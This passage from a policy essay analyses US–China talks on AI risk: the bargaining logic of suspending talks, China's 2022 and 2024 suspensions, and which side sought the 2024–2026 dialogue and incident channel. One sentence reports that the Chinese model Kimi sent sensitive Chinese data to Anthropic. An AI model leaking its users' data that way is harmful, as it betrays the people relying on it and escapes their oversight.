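In most disputes, a side that carries out a threat to stop talking loses a little time and goodwill. In talks about a shared danger, it also makes itself less safe. B's monthly loss, c, then depends on how much the talks reduce the risk of an accident and how badly an accident would hurt B.

Suppose B would lose 100 in an accident, and the talks lower the chance of one by 0.2 percentage points a month. Each month without talks then adds 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 to B's expected loss, the figure used above. Changing B's beliefs changes the result, even if the real danger stays the same. In each case below, B still has a 0.3 chance of winning a concession worth 6.

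| What B believes | Loss over twelve months | Expected gain | Does suspension pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks lower the monthly risk by 0.2 points; an accident would cost B 100 | 2.4 | 1.8 | No |
| Talks lower the monthly risk by 0.05 points; an accident would cost B 100 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Talks lower the monthly risk by 0.2 points; an accident would cost B 50 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Talks lower the monthly risk by 0.4 points; an accident would cost B 100 | 4.8 | 1.8 | No |

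A government that doubts the danger of AI sees less to lose in suspending safety talks than one that fears it, so it can more easily threaten to do so. The same is true of a government that takes the danger seriously but thinks the talks do nothing to reduce it, or expects any accident to happen in the other country and stay there. In all these cases, the more frightened government is at a disadvantage, but it can improve its position by convincing the other that the danger is real. Exchanging evidence about accidents may therefore help it bargain, apart from whatever the two sides learn about safety.

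A greater danger also raises A's loss from a suspension, which makes A more likely to give in, so it doesn't automatically protect A. In the last row of the table, B's threat would become believable again if the chance of a concession rose from 0.3 to more than 0.8. That could happen if A were terrified and B knew it. But if both governments see the danger grow by the same amount, B will usually have more to lose as well, and its threat should become less believable.

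B has an obvious reason to hide its fear, but A can look for signs of it in what B does at home. If B's regulators demand strict tests of powerful models and its leaders warn their officials about losing control of AI, B will have trouble seeming indifferent. Such actions would prove that B fears the danger, but not that it thinks talks with A would help.

A suspension that hurts the side imposing it can also send a stronger signal once it happens. In work on economic interdependence and conflict, Mark Crescenzi noted an argument by Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer that governments signal resolve by cutting economic ties, which encourages their opponents to seek a settlement. If the same is true of safety talks, A should largely discount B's threats to leave valuable talks but take an actual departure very seriously. A could still misread the signal, because B might have left after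 deciding that the talks were worthless.

A threat to skip a dialogue should be easier to believe than a threat to close an incident channel. When a dialogue is held once a year, a government that suspends it loses almost nothing in the months between meetings. An incident channel is useful only if it works on the day of an accident, which nobody can predict, so a government that closes it takes a risk every day.

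### Eight channels in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan at the start of August 2022, over strong objections from Beijing, which regards the island as part of China. On 5 August the Chinese government stopped eight kinds of contact with Washington. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists them. China cancelled talks between regional military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on military safety at sea. It suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

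Beijing made no demand in this announcement and set no condition for reopening the channels. Pelosi had already left Taiwan, so Washington could not have called off the visit in return. Beijing may have had an unspoken demand that no other senior American politician make such a trip. In April 2023 Pelosi's successor as Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei. If fear of Beijing's reaction influenced that choice, China's large military exercises around the island in 2022 are a more likely cause than the cancelled meetings.

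At their meeting in Bali in November 2022, Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks, three months after China suspended them, although Washington had not changed its policy on Taiwan. The military contacts stayed suspended for another year, until the two presidents agreed to restore them at Woodside in November 2023.

During that time Beijing did seek a concession in exchange for one military meeting. In 2018 the United States had sanctioned Li Shangfu, a general, over purchases of Russian weapons, and in March 2023 he became China's defence minister. When Washington proposed that Li meet the American defence secretary in Singapore that June, Beijing declined and complained about the sanctions. Washington kept them in place. Xi dismissed Li in October for unrelated reasons, a few weeks before the Woodside summit. That removed the obstacle without an American concession.

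Drug cooperation came closest to a successful case of hostage-taking. In 2020, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to a Chinese police forensic institute, citing abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Chinese officials complained that the restriction hindered cooperation against drugs. The department lifted it in November 2023, as Biden and Xi agreed to resume that cooperation. American officials justified the decision by pointing to China's willingness to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

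Washington wanted this cooperation badly. When China suspended it, Washington was already blaming China for failing to stop synthetic opioids from reaching Americans, as ABC 17 News' *China suspends cooperation with US on range of issues* reported. In return for restoring it, Beijing obtained a concession it had asked for on export restrictions against a police laboratory, but nothing on Taiwan. The concession was partly related to counternarcotics, since the laboratory's work includes identifying drugs. It was also much smaller than a concession on arms for Taiwan would have been, and Washington may have considered it minor.

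These outcomes fit the condition for suspension fairly well. Both countries could still cut emissions on their own during the three-month pause in climate talks, so Beijing risked little by suspending them. The drug trade was killing far more Americans than Chinese, so withholding drug cooperation did Beijing little harm but hurt Washington.

A collision between warships or aircraft would endanger both sides, so unequal demand for military talks seems harder to explain. But Beijing objected to American patrols near its coast, and it may have reasoned that making them safer would also make them easier to continue. If so, it saw less value in the talks than Washington did.

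### Arms control in July 2024

The second precedent concerns nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in Washington on 6 November 2023, and the Americans wanted another round. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that China had decided to "hold off" on it because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. For talks to resume, he said, Washington had to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions for dialogue and exchange" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

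This time Beijing named a grievance that Washington could address. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four sales that the United States had approved since the November meeting, including military electronics, drones and spare parts for fighter aircraft. Together they were worth just over $1 billion, though approval does not always lead to a contract. In April Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan.

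Lin did not say how much restraint would be enough. Washington might have had to cancel the latest sale, promise to approve no more for a year, or stop arming Taiwan altogether. A government cannot easily meet a demand that hasn't been specified, and it has reason to fear that any concession would only be the first. If Beijing did want an end to the sales, it was asking for a great deal, because American law commits the government to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons and support for doing so is strong in both parties. Washington was unlikely to give up the sales for a second day of arms-control discussions.

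The Biden administration did not concede. Its State Department spokesman, Matthew Miller, said that China's decision undermined strategic stability and increased the risk of an arms race, and that Washington remained open to practical measures to reduce risk. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports other American criticism that Beijing was following Russia's lead on nuclear arms control. In October the administration approved nearly $2 billion more in arms for Taiwan, including an air-defence system. Biden left office in January 2025 without a second round of the consultations.

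Yet four months after Lin's announcement, Biden and Xi agreed on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons. Beijing had suspended talks between officials but not between presidents, so each side lost less. The agreement also suggests that a government can suspend a dialogue and still discuss the parts of its subject that it wants to.

### Punishment or a price?

Both suspensions may have had little to do with winning concessions. Beijing called its measures of August 2022 countermeasures and announced them along with sanctions on Pelosi and her family. *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi* (Wang, 2022) reports that when American officials suggested Beijing had overreacted, the foreign ministry answered that the moves were justified and not excessive. That answer fits punishment better than bargaining, because a government seeking concessions has more reason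 to discuss what would end the suspension.

Domestic politics could also explain the announcement. Beijing had publicly warned against Pelosi's visit, and she went anyway. Chinese leaders would have looked weak to their own public if they had done nothing, and cancelling meetings was safer than many of the military responses open to them. In the condition above, r could have been large enough to justify the suspension even if p was zero.

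Washington has behaved in much the same way. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States. The Biden administration was under heavy criticism at home and set no clear conditions for rescheduling. Blinken went in June, although Beijing had never accepted the American account of the balloon. It would be odd to call that postponement attempted extortion, and the same standard should apply to Beijing.

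The evidence from July 2024 is more mixed. Lin stated a condition, as one would expect if China wanted a concession. But he was answering a question about American complaints that China had already declined a new round and failed to respond properly to earlier proposals, so Beijing seems to have refused first and publicly blamed the arms sales afterwards. China might have declined in any case, because it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and had long resisted negotiating about them. On that reading, Lin was giving an excuse, or in Oye's terms an explanation, and halting the sales would not necessarily have brought Chinese officials back.

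The day after Lin's announcement, Global Times quoted Chinese analysts who blamed Washington, arguing that it was damaging the atmosphere for consultations while still focusing on containing China. This is consistent with a sincere view that talks cannot work without some trust. It is also what a government would want its newspapers to print if it had no interest in the talks and wanted to avoid blame for ending them.

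Punishment and bargaining can overlap, since a government may punish one visit to prevent the next, but they call for different responses from the eager side. If the other government wants a concession, granting one may reopen the talks. If it is punishing an offence, a concession would be wasted, and the talks may resume with time or a new summit, as the climate talks did. Punishment better explains the original decision in August 2022, though some bargaining followed over the police laboratory and Li's sanctions. Beijing's low interest in the consultations seems to explain its July 2024 decision as much as the arms sales do.

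### Does linkage produce agreements?

Two suspensions by one government are too few to show how often linkage succeeds. The best statistical evidence comes from negotiations over military alliances rather than safety talks. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied attempts to form alliances in Europe between 1860 and 1945. Earlier datasets included only signed alliances, so Poast searched diplomatic histories for failed negotiations. He then matched negotiations that included an offer of trade cooperation with similar ones that did not.

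An offer of trade raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. That figure may be too high, because historians could have missed offers made in negotiations that failed. After allowing for missed offers, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points, which is still substantial.

Linkage was rare, however. In a wider set of 308 alliance negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 succeeded, Poast found only 12 trade offers and 8 offers of aid. When he applied the matching method to 1815–1859, trade offers appeared to lower the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. The sample was very small, so the exact figure is unreliable. But Poast had reason to expect that the offers would not help, because European governments did not yet value free trade highly and many suspected that Britain promoted it for its own benefit. Offering a concession that the other side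 does not want, or regards as a trick, may do more harm than offering nothing. James Morrow, a political scientist, had also warned in 1992 that offering linkage could look like weakness.

Agricultural trade provides some further support. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union and found that more linkage went with more liberalization. Davis argued that linkage helps overcome domestic resistance to opening farm markets because it gives other groups a stake in the result. However, Davis inferred the amount of linkage from the institutional setting of each negotiation and did not count the offers negotiators made.

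Poast's results concern offers and provide little evidence about threats to break off talks. In 1816 Britain told Spain that it would help suppress revolts in Spain's colonies only if Spain opened them to trade, and Spain refused. Britain was demanding a concession in return for help, not withdrawing from something it also valued. A record of successful and failed walkouts would be better evidence of whether a government could win chips or tariff cuts by suspending AI risk talks.

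Such a record would be hard to compile, because a threat that works does not lead to a walkout. Many attempts to coerce a government with economic sanctions end at the threat stage, before anyone imposes a sanction. If a government gives in to a private threat to suspend safety talks, the talks continue and the public sees only a delayed arms sale or a dropped complaint. The suspensions of 2022 and 2024 are visible because no such concession prevented them, so they probably make threats look less effective than they are.

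## Which government has wanted the talks more, from 2023 to 2026?

Governments do not publish how much they value AI risk talks, so outsiders have to infer it from how governments act. The signs include proposing a meeting, sending experts or diplomats, keeping the other side waiting, hurrying to announce the result, and letting a dialogue lapse. Any of these can be misleading. The United States repeatedly asked North Vietnam for talks because it was strong enough to risk looking eager. A minister may announce a dialogue to please voters, and a dialogue may lapse because an election has replaced the officials who ran it. The signs are more reliable when several of them agree, which they seldom did between 2023 and 2026.

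### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks at the Woodside summit, and the two sides met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, name its heads as Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant to the president, and Seth Center of the State Department. Chhabra and Center brought technical experts, who outlined the dangers they thought the two countries most clearly shared.

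China's Foreign Ministry gave the lead to its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages relations with the United States and does not specialize in technology. The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator played supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs. The Chinese delegates used the meeting to object to American export controls on AI chips. Singer (2026) concludes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two sides came expecting different conversations.

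American accounts usually describe the Chinese team as diplomats or foreign policy officials and leave out the supporting agencies, whose presence suggests Beijing could have held a more technical discussion if it had wanted one. Geopolitechs argues that Beijing treated the dialogue much as it had treated earlier climate talks, partly as a technical exchange and partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. Afterwards the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both said they wanted to continue.

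Washington's choice of delegates for the Geneva talks suggests that it wanted to discuss AI risks more than Beijing did. It also wanted a specific commitment. Less than two weeks before the talks, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had already done.

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, gives a different account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He says that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue". He was well placed to know of private requests. But he gives no dates or examples, and he was arguing for tighter export controls, which are easier to defend if Beijing wants the talks enough to attend despite them.

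Both accounts may be right, because Beijing could have sought the meeting while Washington sought a technical agenda for it. McGuire believes that Beijing saw the talks as a chance to get the technology it needed to catch up. A government with that aim would ask for a meeting and then send people to argue about chips. Neither government got much of what it wanted, since Washington did not loosen the chip rules and the Americans went home without a cooperation project.

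Beijing nevertheless agreed with Washington to arrange a second round of talks when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited in August 2024, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* records. Only six weeks earlier, China had announced that it was suspending nuclear arms-control consultations because of a dispute over Taiwan. Beijing may have kept the AI talks open during the same dispute because it valued them more, or because it expected them to put less pressure on its weapons programmes.

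The second round never took place. It is unclear which side failed to propose a date, and Biden's party lost the presidential election that November, so the lapse is weak evidence of how much either government wanted the talks.

### The silence of 2025

Washington's interest fell after Trump took office. On his first day he revoked a Biden order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as "relatively lukewarm" and more concerned with chips and computing power, although many people had expected it to restart the dialogue with Beijing.

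Beijing was promoting AI governance worldwide. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai, and Beijing published an action plan for global AI governance. When Xi met Trump in South Korea at the end of October, China's account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects the two countries could cooperate on. After Trump left for home, Xi promoted the organization to Asia-Pacific leaders.

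Chinese leaders clearly wanted some form of AI diplomacy in 2025, but not necessarily a closed meeting with the Americans. A world organization could give China influence over technical standards and win it friends among developing countries. It was also partly an alternative to talks with Washington, because China could present itself as a responsible AI power without American help. The events of that year are better evidence of low American demand than of high Chinese demand.

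The silence also harmed both governments less than it might have, because their experts kept meeting. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by a security studies centre in Beijing, describes a meeting in Dubai in November. More than 30 participants, including a former senior Pentagon official, worked on a scheme for ranking AI risks and discussed what each side meant by "loss of control". Such experts could tell their governments what they learned.

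### How Mythos changed the calculation

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. The company decided not to release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart official talks, and five weeks later Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold them.

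Attackers can use such vulnerabilities to break into banks, hospitals or power grids. According to Singer, Bessent warned that American banks could face large-scale attacks and urged the industry to prepare. Washington could pressure Anthropic but had little influence over Chinese developers. Almost all of them release open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon. American banks could repair their own software, but only Beijing could restrain the Chinese companies that might openly release a model like Mythos.

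Mythos probably raised Beijing's interest as well. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to it so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. None of these organizations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese researchers were also taking extreme risks more seriously by then. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for such risks and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to Anthropic's. If Mythos alarmed both governments equally, it gave them more reason to meet but didn't change which one wanted the talks more.

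The evidence that Mythos changed American policy is largely its timing, though Bessent also named the model in the CNBC interview where he said the two countries would discuss guardrails. Trump's trip had been planned since the previous autumn, so Mythos may explain why the presidents discussed AI in Beijing but not why they met.

The announcements give mixed evidence about which government wanted the talks more. Bessent spoke first, telling CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described as confirmation of Bessent's remarks. The White House fact sheet on the summit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, more than 400 beef facilities and poultry, but does not mention AI. Bessent was evidently keen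 to publicize the dialogue. The White House may have considered it minor, or may not have wanted to appear to have asked for it.

### Who wanted the incident channel?

Another four months passed before officials discussed AI in person. In July MacCarthy and Schonander repeated a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top committee. China instead sent He Lifeng, who already ran its trade negotiations, and he met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Neither government chose an AI specialist to lead its team.

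The talks took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026).

The Chinese side said much less about the talks. Its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, described them as "not bad". Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contained only one sentence on AI and did not mention the American proposal. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. The two governments had agreed to the channel by the end of that week.

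The proposal was therefore American, and so was most of the public effort to promote it. Bessent later said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But in September Beijing agreed to a channel even though, according to Greer, the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. In Stanciuc's judgement, those controls were the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen, and the Chinese delegates had spent part of the Geneva meeting on them.

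Bessent thought Beijing had become frightened of its own models. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports his view that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". Bessent pointed to an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If he was right, Chinese demand for talks had risen since May. But he was guessing at Beijing's motives, and Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) made the opposite guess, that Washington had called for the talks because it feared falling behind.

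Brown's article appeared on 3 October, a week after the White House announced the channel, yet it described the notification process as something Bessent still planned to propose. Bessent may have meant the working details, or he may have given the interview earlier. On 10 November he still spoke of the channel as one the two countries were setting up. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

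Bessent had also put pre-release model testing and human authority over important decisions on the American agenda. China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither. According to a commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, Beijing has not set out clear public objectives for the renewed dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda. Beijing may have cared less about the details. It may also have been cautious, since announcing what it wanted would have made it easier for Washington to demand something in return.

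### Shenzhen and the missing round

In the week before the November summit, Bessent and the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at a dinner in New York. Bessent said the American side would focus on "super intelligence" in its talks with China in Shenzhen, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Phoenix TV also reported that Xie called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture.

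By the eve of the summit, Washington's priorities looked different. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reports that American officials said the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. Trump had said he wanted to discuss nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine. That same day, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI.

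On 19 November Trump told the region's leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. When the two leaders met, Xi urged their countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump was rejecting rules for every country, which does not rule out talks between two, so the contrast does not necessarily show that Xi was keener on them. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, as EconoTimes relays it, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The account describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

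It is unclear whether the dialogue round planned for November took place. In September Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). But Stanciuc reported the same day that the two sides had not set a date, place or format. The White House then promised an exchange by November. On 17 November, the day before the regional summit opened, the governments had still not announced a separate date.

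Officials may have met quietly beside the summit, or the two sides may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The AI result that Bessent described after the trip, the understanding on military decisions, came from the presidents, so it is not evidence that the planned round took place or produced anything. If the round was delayed, either government could have been the cause, possibly because of ordinary scheduling problems.

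### Are talks possible because America is ahead?

In the CNBC interview, Bessent also gave the US lead in AI as a reason the coming talks on guardrails were possible. He called the United States the "undisputed leader" and said China was "substantially behind us", though with a very advanced industry of its own.

This could mean that the country that is behind wants to talk because it fears what the leader can do. It could also mean that the leader can safely talk because a little caution will not make it lose the race. The second explanation resembles Mastro's finding that the stronger side in a war could offer talks without fear of looking weak.

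Neither version by itself explains why the talks resumed in 2026, because American companies were also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks produced little, and in 2025, when Washington hardly pursued talks at all. Their lead might still be a necessary condition for the resumption, but that would be hard to test without a period in which China led.

McGuire agrees that Beijing's attitude depends on the size of America's lead, but he thinks the lead is too small. In May 2026 he put it at eight months, short enough for Beijing to believe it could catch up and so refuse any limits that might slow it down. He argued that tighter export controls could extend the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, and that Beijing would then be more likely to want negotiations that also put modest limits on American AI. If he is right, America's lead in 2026 was large enough to get China to a meeting but not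 to a serious agreement.

In October Bessent gave a reason that is in tension with his first one. He told Brown's outlet, Axios, that Chinese models were perhaps 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and that anyone in the world could import them without guardrails. On this account, the danger comes from how close China is. Almost any gap would fit his theory if he replied that China is close enough to be dangerous and far enough behind to be willing to talk.

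In his Fox News interview, Trump also said that America was leading "by a lot", but unlike Bessent he treated the competition as an obstacle to guardrails. Bessent's claim that the talks are happening because America is winning also makes it harder to accuse him of begging for them, so it is weak evidence about which side asked for the talks.

### Who wanted what?

The answer changes with the thing each government might have wanted.

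| | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official meeting | Both; McGuire says Beijing had long sought one | Beijing probably more, though it gave priority to worldwide forums | Both; Bessent promoted the talks most publicly |
| A technical discussion of AI risks | Washington | Neither government visibly; unofficial experts continued | Washington, including the incident channel |
| Export controls on the agenda | Beijing | Beijing | Beijing, though it accepted talks without them |
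| Binding limits on AI | Neither sought them from the other; Beijing promoted worldwide governance | The same | The same; Trump openly opposed global rules |

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons does not belong in the last row, although Washington had asked for it. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. Both governments already thought that humans should control nuclear weapons, and they negotiated only when and how to say so. Beijing's public agreement still mattered to Washington, but Beijing did not have to change its policy to give it.

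The strongest evidence that Washington wanted the talks more is the incident channel, which it proposed and then promoted while Beijing said little. The case that Beijing wanted them more is strongest in 2025, and it rests partly on Beijing's interest in global institutions, which Washington could not satisfy by attending a meeting. For 2023–24, the answer depends largely on how much one trusts McGuire's single sentence.

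### What public behaviour can reveal

Talking about what "Washington" or "Beijing" wants also hides disagreements within each government. In the autumn of 2026, Bessent promoted the dialogue, while Kratsios warned against letting it grow into global governance and Rubio had nothing to announce. On the Chinese side, diplomats led in 2024 and trade negotiators in 2026. A government can therefore seem keener on the talks because a different ministry has taken over, even if its leader values them no more than before.

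Mastro was able to study records of wartime governments' internal debates about whether to talk. Without similar records for AI risk talks, outsiders can only set rough limits on what the talks are worth to each side. If Washington refuses to ease chip controls while believing that its refusal will end the talks, it values the talks less than what it would lose by easing the controls. If it expects Beijing to attend anyway, the refusal doesn't show how much it values the talks. If Beijing attends even though chips aren't discussed and it gets no concession elsewhere, it must see some benefit in attending.

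These limits leave open which government wanted the talks more. Suppose Washington would lose 15 points of value by easing the controls. It would refuse to ease them if the talks were worth 10 points to it and 4 to Beijing, and also if those values were reversed. Beijing would attend in both cases. Refusals of smaller requests would narrow the range of possible values, but governments seldom make them public.

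## What do American critics fear the talks will give away?

American critics of AI risk talks worry about what Washington might do to get a meeting, or what the meeting might lead to. Few object to the meeting itself. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, said on 10 November 2026 that the Chinese Communist Party "would just love dialogue dialogue dialogue" while it carried on as before, and that Trump did not need a deal (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation*, 2026). Yet in a television interview that month, he called conversations that reduce nuclear risk important (Select Committee on the CCP, *ICYMI*, 2026).

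The disagreement does not follow party lines. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue. In September, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

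Critics name five possible losses. Talks could give Beijing standing as a co-author of the world's AI rules, or a way to obtain American chips. Washington could delay sanctions and controls to keep a meeting on the calendar. American experts could reveal technical secrets, and Washington could end up keeping promises that Beijing breaks. Many critics have only one or two of these fears. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, for example, welcomed talks in May 2026 and warned mainly about signed promises.

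### "We give up the farm"

The general complaint predates the new dialogue. Gallagher (2023), writing in the Wall Street Journal when he held Moolenaar's post, accused the Biden administration of reviving "zombie engagement", an approach to China that he said had failed for 30 years. "We give up the farm simply to get to the negotiating table," he wrote, adding that Washington faces a new round of concessions once it gets there. Larison (2023), in *Gallagher's Zombie Militarism*, quotes the passage to attack it and considers Gallagher's own approach far more dangerous.

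Gallagher was describing two US concessions, one to get the first meeting and another to keep the talks going.

In *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, accused Biden of prioritizing a short-term thaw over long-term victory and "processes over outcomes". According to the South China Morning Post's *US policy on China must pivot to cold-war stance from managing competition*, they expected this to yield little cooperation and to convince Chinese leaders that they could destabilize the world with impunity. The Geneva talks a month later did yield little. But cooperation can fail without Washington giving anything away, and the two men were criticizing Biden's whole China policy rather than one meeting on AI.

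Supporters of talks reply that attending need not mean giving anything up. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), all from American research and policy groups, describe a trip to China in April 2026 on which they discussed loss of control over AI. They argue that finding common cause on such risks "is not a concession". That is true almost by definition if a government gives up nothing to get or keep the talks. Critics therefore have to argue that some concessions are hard to see, either because Beijing gains from the meeting itself or because Washington quietly holds off on things it would otherwise have done.

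### Who can make Beijing a co-author?

Before the Beijing summit, an analyst told MeriTalk that he expected Xi to present China as a co-leader in global AI governance. Critics fear that regular talks would make that claim more convincing.

Such standing could mean that Washington treats China as an equal, that China gets a formal role in writing rules, or that other countries trust it to handle AI responsibly. Of these, Washington can grant only equal treatment on its own. Bessent did so in May, before the new dialogue's first round, when he spoke of two AI superpowers, though China already held that position whatever American officials called it. Summit hosts, UN members and standards bodies decide who writes international rules.

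The Geneva meeting of May 2024 offers little evidence that talks confer standing. China went home without a joint statement to show other governments. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes that the United States did not invite China when it gathered a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months later. On 1 July 2024, seven weeks after Geneva, the United Nations General Assembly did adopt a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with American support. But China had backed an American AI resolution that March, so Washington may just have been returning the favour. And Britain had already invited China to the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023.

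The Geneva talks are a weak test of this fear because officials below cabinet rank met only once and published very little. A regular dialogue launched by two presidents, with a warning line, gives Beijing more to present as an achievement.

Refusing to talk can also help Beijing's standing. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren argue that staying away doesn't reduce the risk and only leaves Americans out while others build the frameworks. Events in 2025 give this some support, since China promoted its own global AI organization while Washington stayed out of official talks.

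Even if attending gives the other side standing, this may reduce what that side can demand in return for the talks. In the earlier example, talks are worth 10 to government A and 4 to government B. If attending also loses A 1 in standing and gains B 2, the talks are worth 9 to A and 6 to B. With k at 1, Nash's rule then sets A's further concession at 1.5 instead of 3, and A ends up with 7.5 instead of 7. B has a new reason to come, so A has less need to offer it chips or tariff cuts. A would be worse off only if it lost more standing than B gained. A critic who is sure that Beijing badly wants the recognition should therefore be a little less afraid that it will also demand chips.

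### Do safety talks lead to chips?

McGuire gives the fullest account of why Beijing might use safety talks to get chips. He thinks Chinese leaders fear falling further behind the United States more than they fear a terrorist with a dangerous model. He notes that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on China's AI development, and he estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. The complaints about chips at Geneva fit this account.

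McGuire, who once worked on arms control with Russia, also cites China's attitude to arms control. Chinese military strategists have called it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that the Soviet Union's concessions in such negotiations contributed to its decline. He adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of that crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

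His diagnosis does not by itself mean that Washington will make concessions. If Beijing wants the talks because it wants chips, Beijing is the side making the request, and Washington can attend and refuse. Washington would be in danger only if it wanted something from the talks, such as a safety agreement, badly enough to offer chips for it. Singer, who supports a dialogue, calls that exchange "chips for safety" and says it should be rejected, as it was in 2024. McGuire would also keep export controls out of any dialogue, while tightening them.

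Chips mattered less at the start of the new dialogue than the Geneva talks had suggested they would. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that chip curbs were notably absent from the Beijing summit, partly because China felt less urgency about getting them eased as it built up its own industry. Beijing may also have expected Washington to refuse, or it may have raised the matter privately.

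Some Democrats thought Trump had already given away US export controls. On 23 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set AI export policy by law rather than leave it to talks with China. A White House spokesman answered that Biden had let critical technologies flow abroad and that Trump's export controls were the most rigorous in modern history. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), which reported the exchange, also said that sales of H200 chips in China brought Nvidia less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

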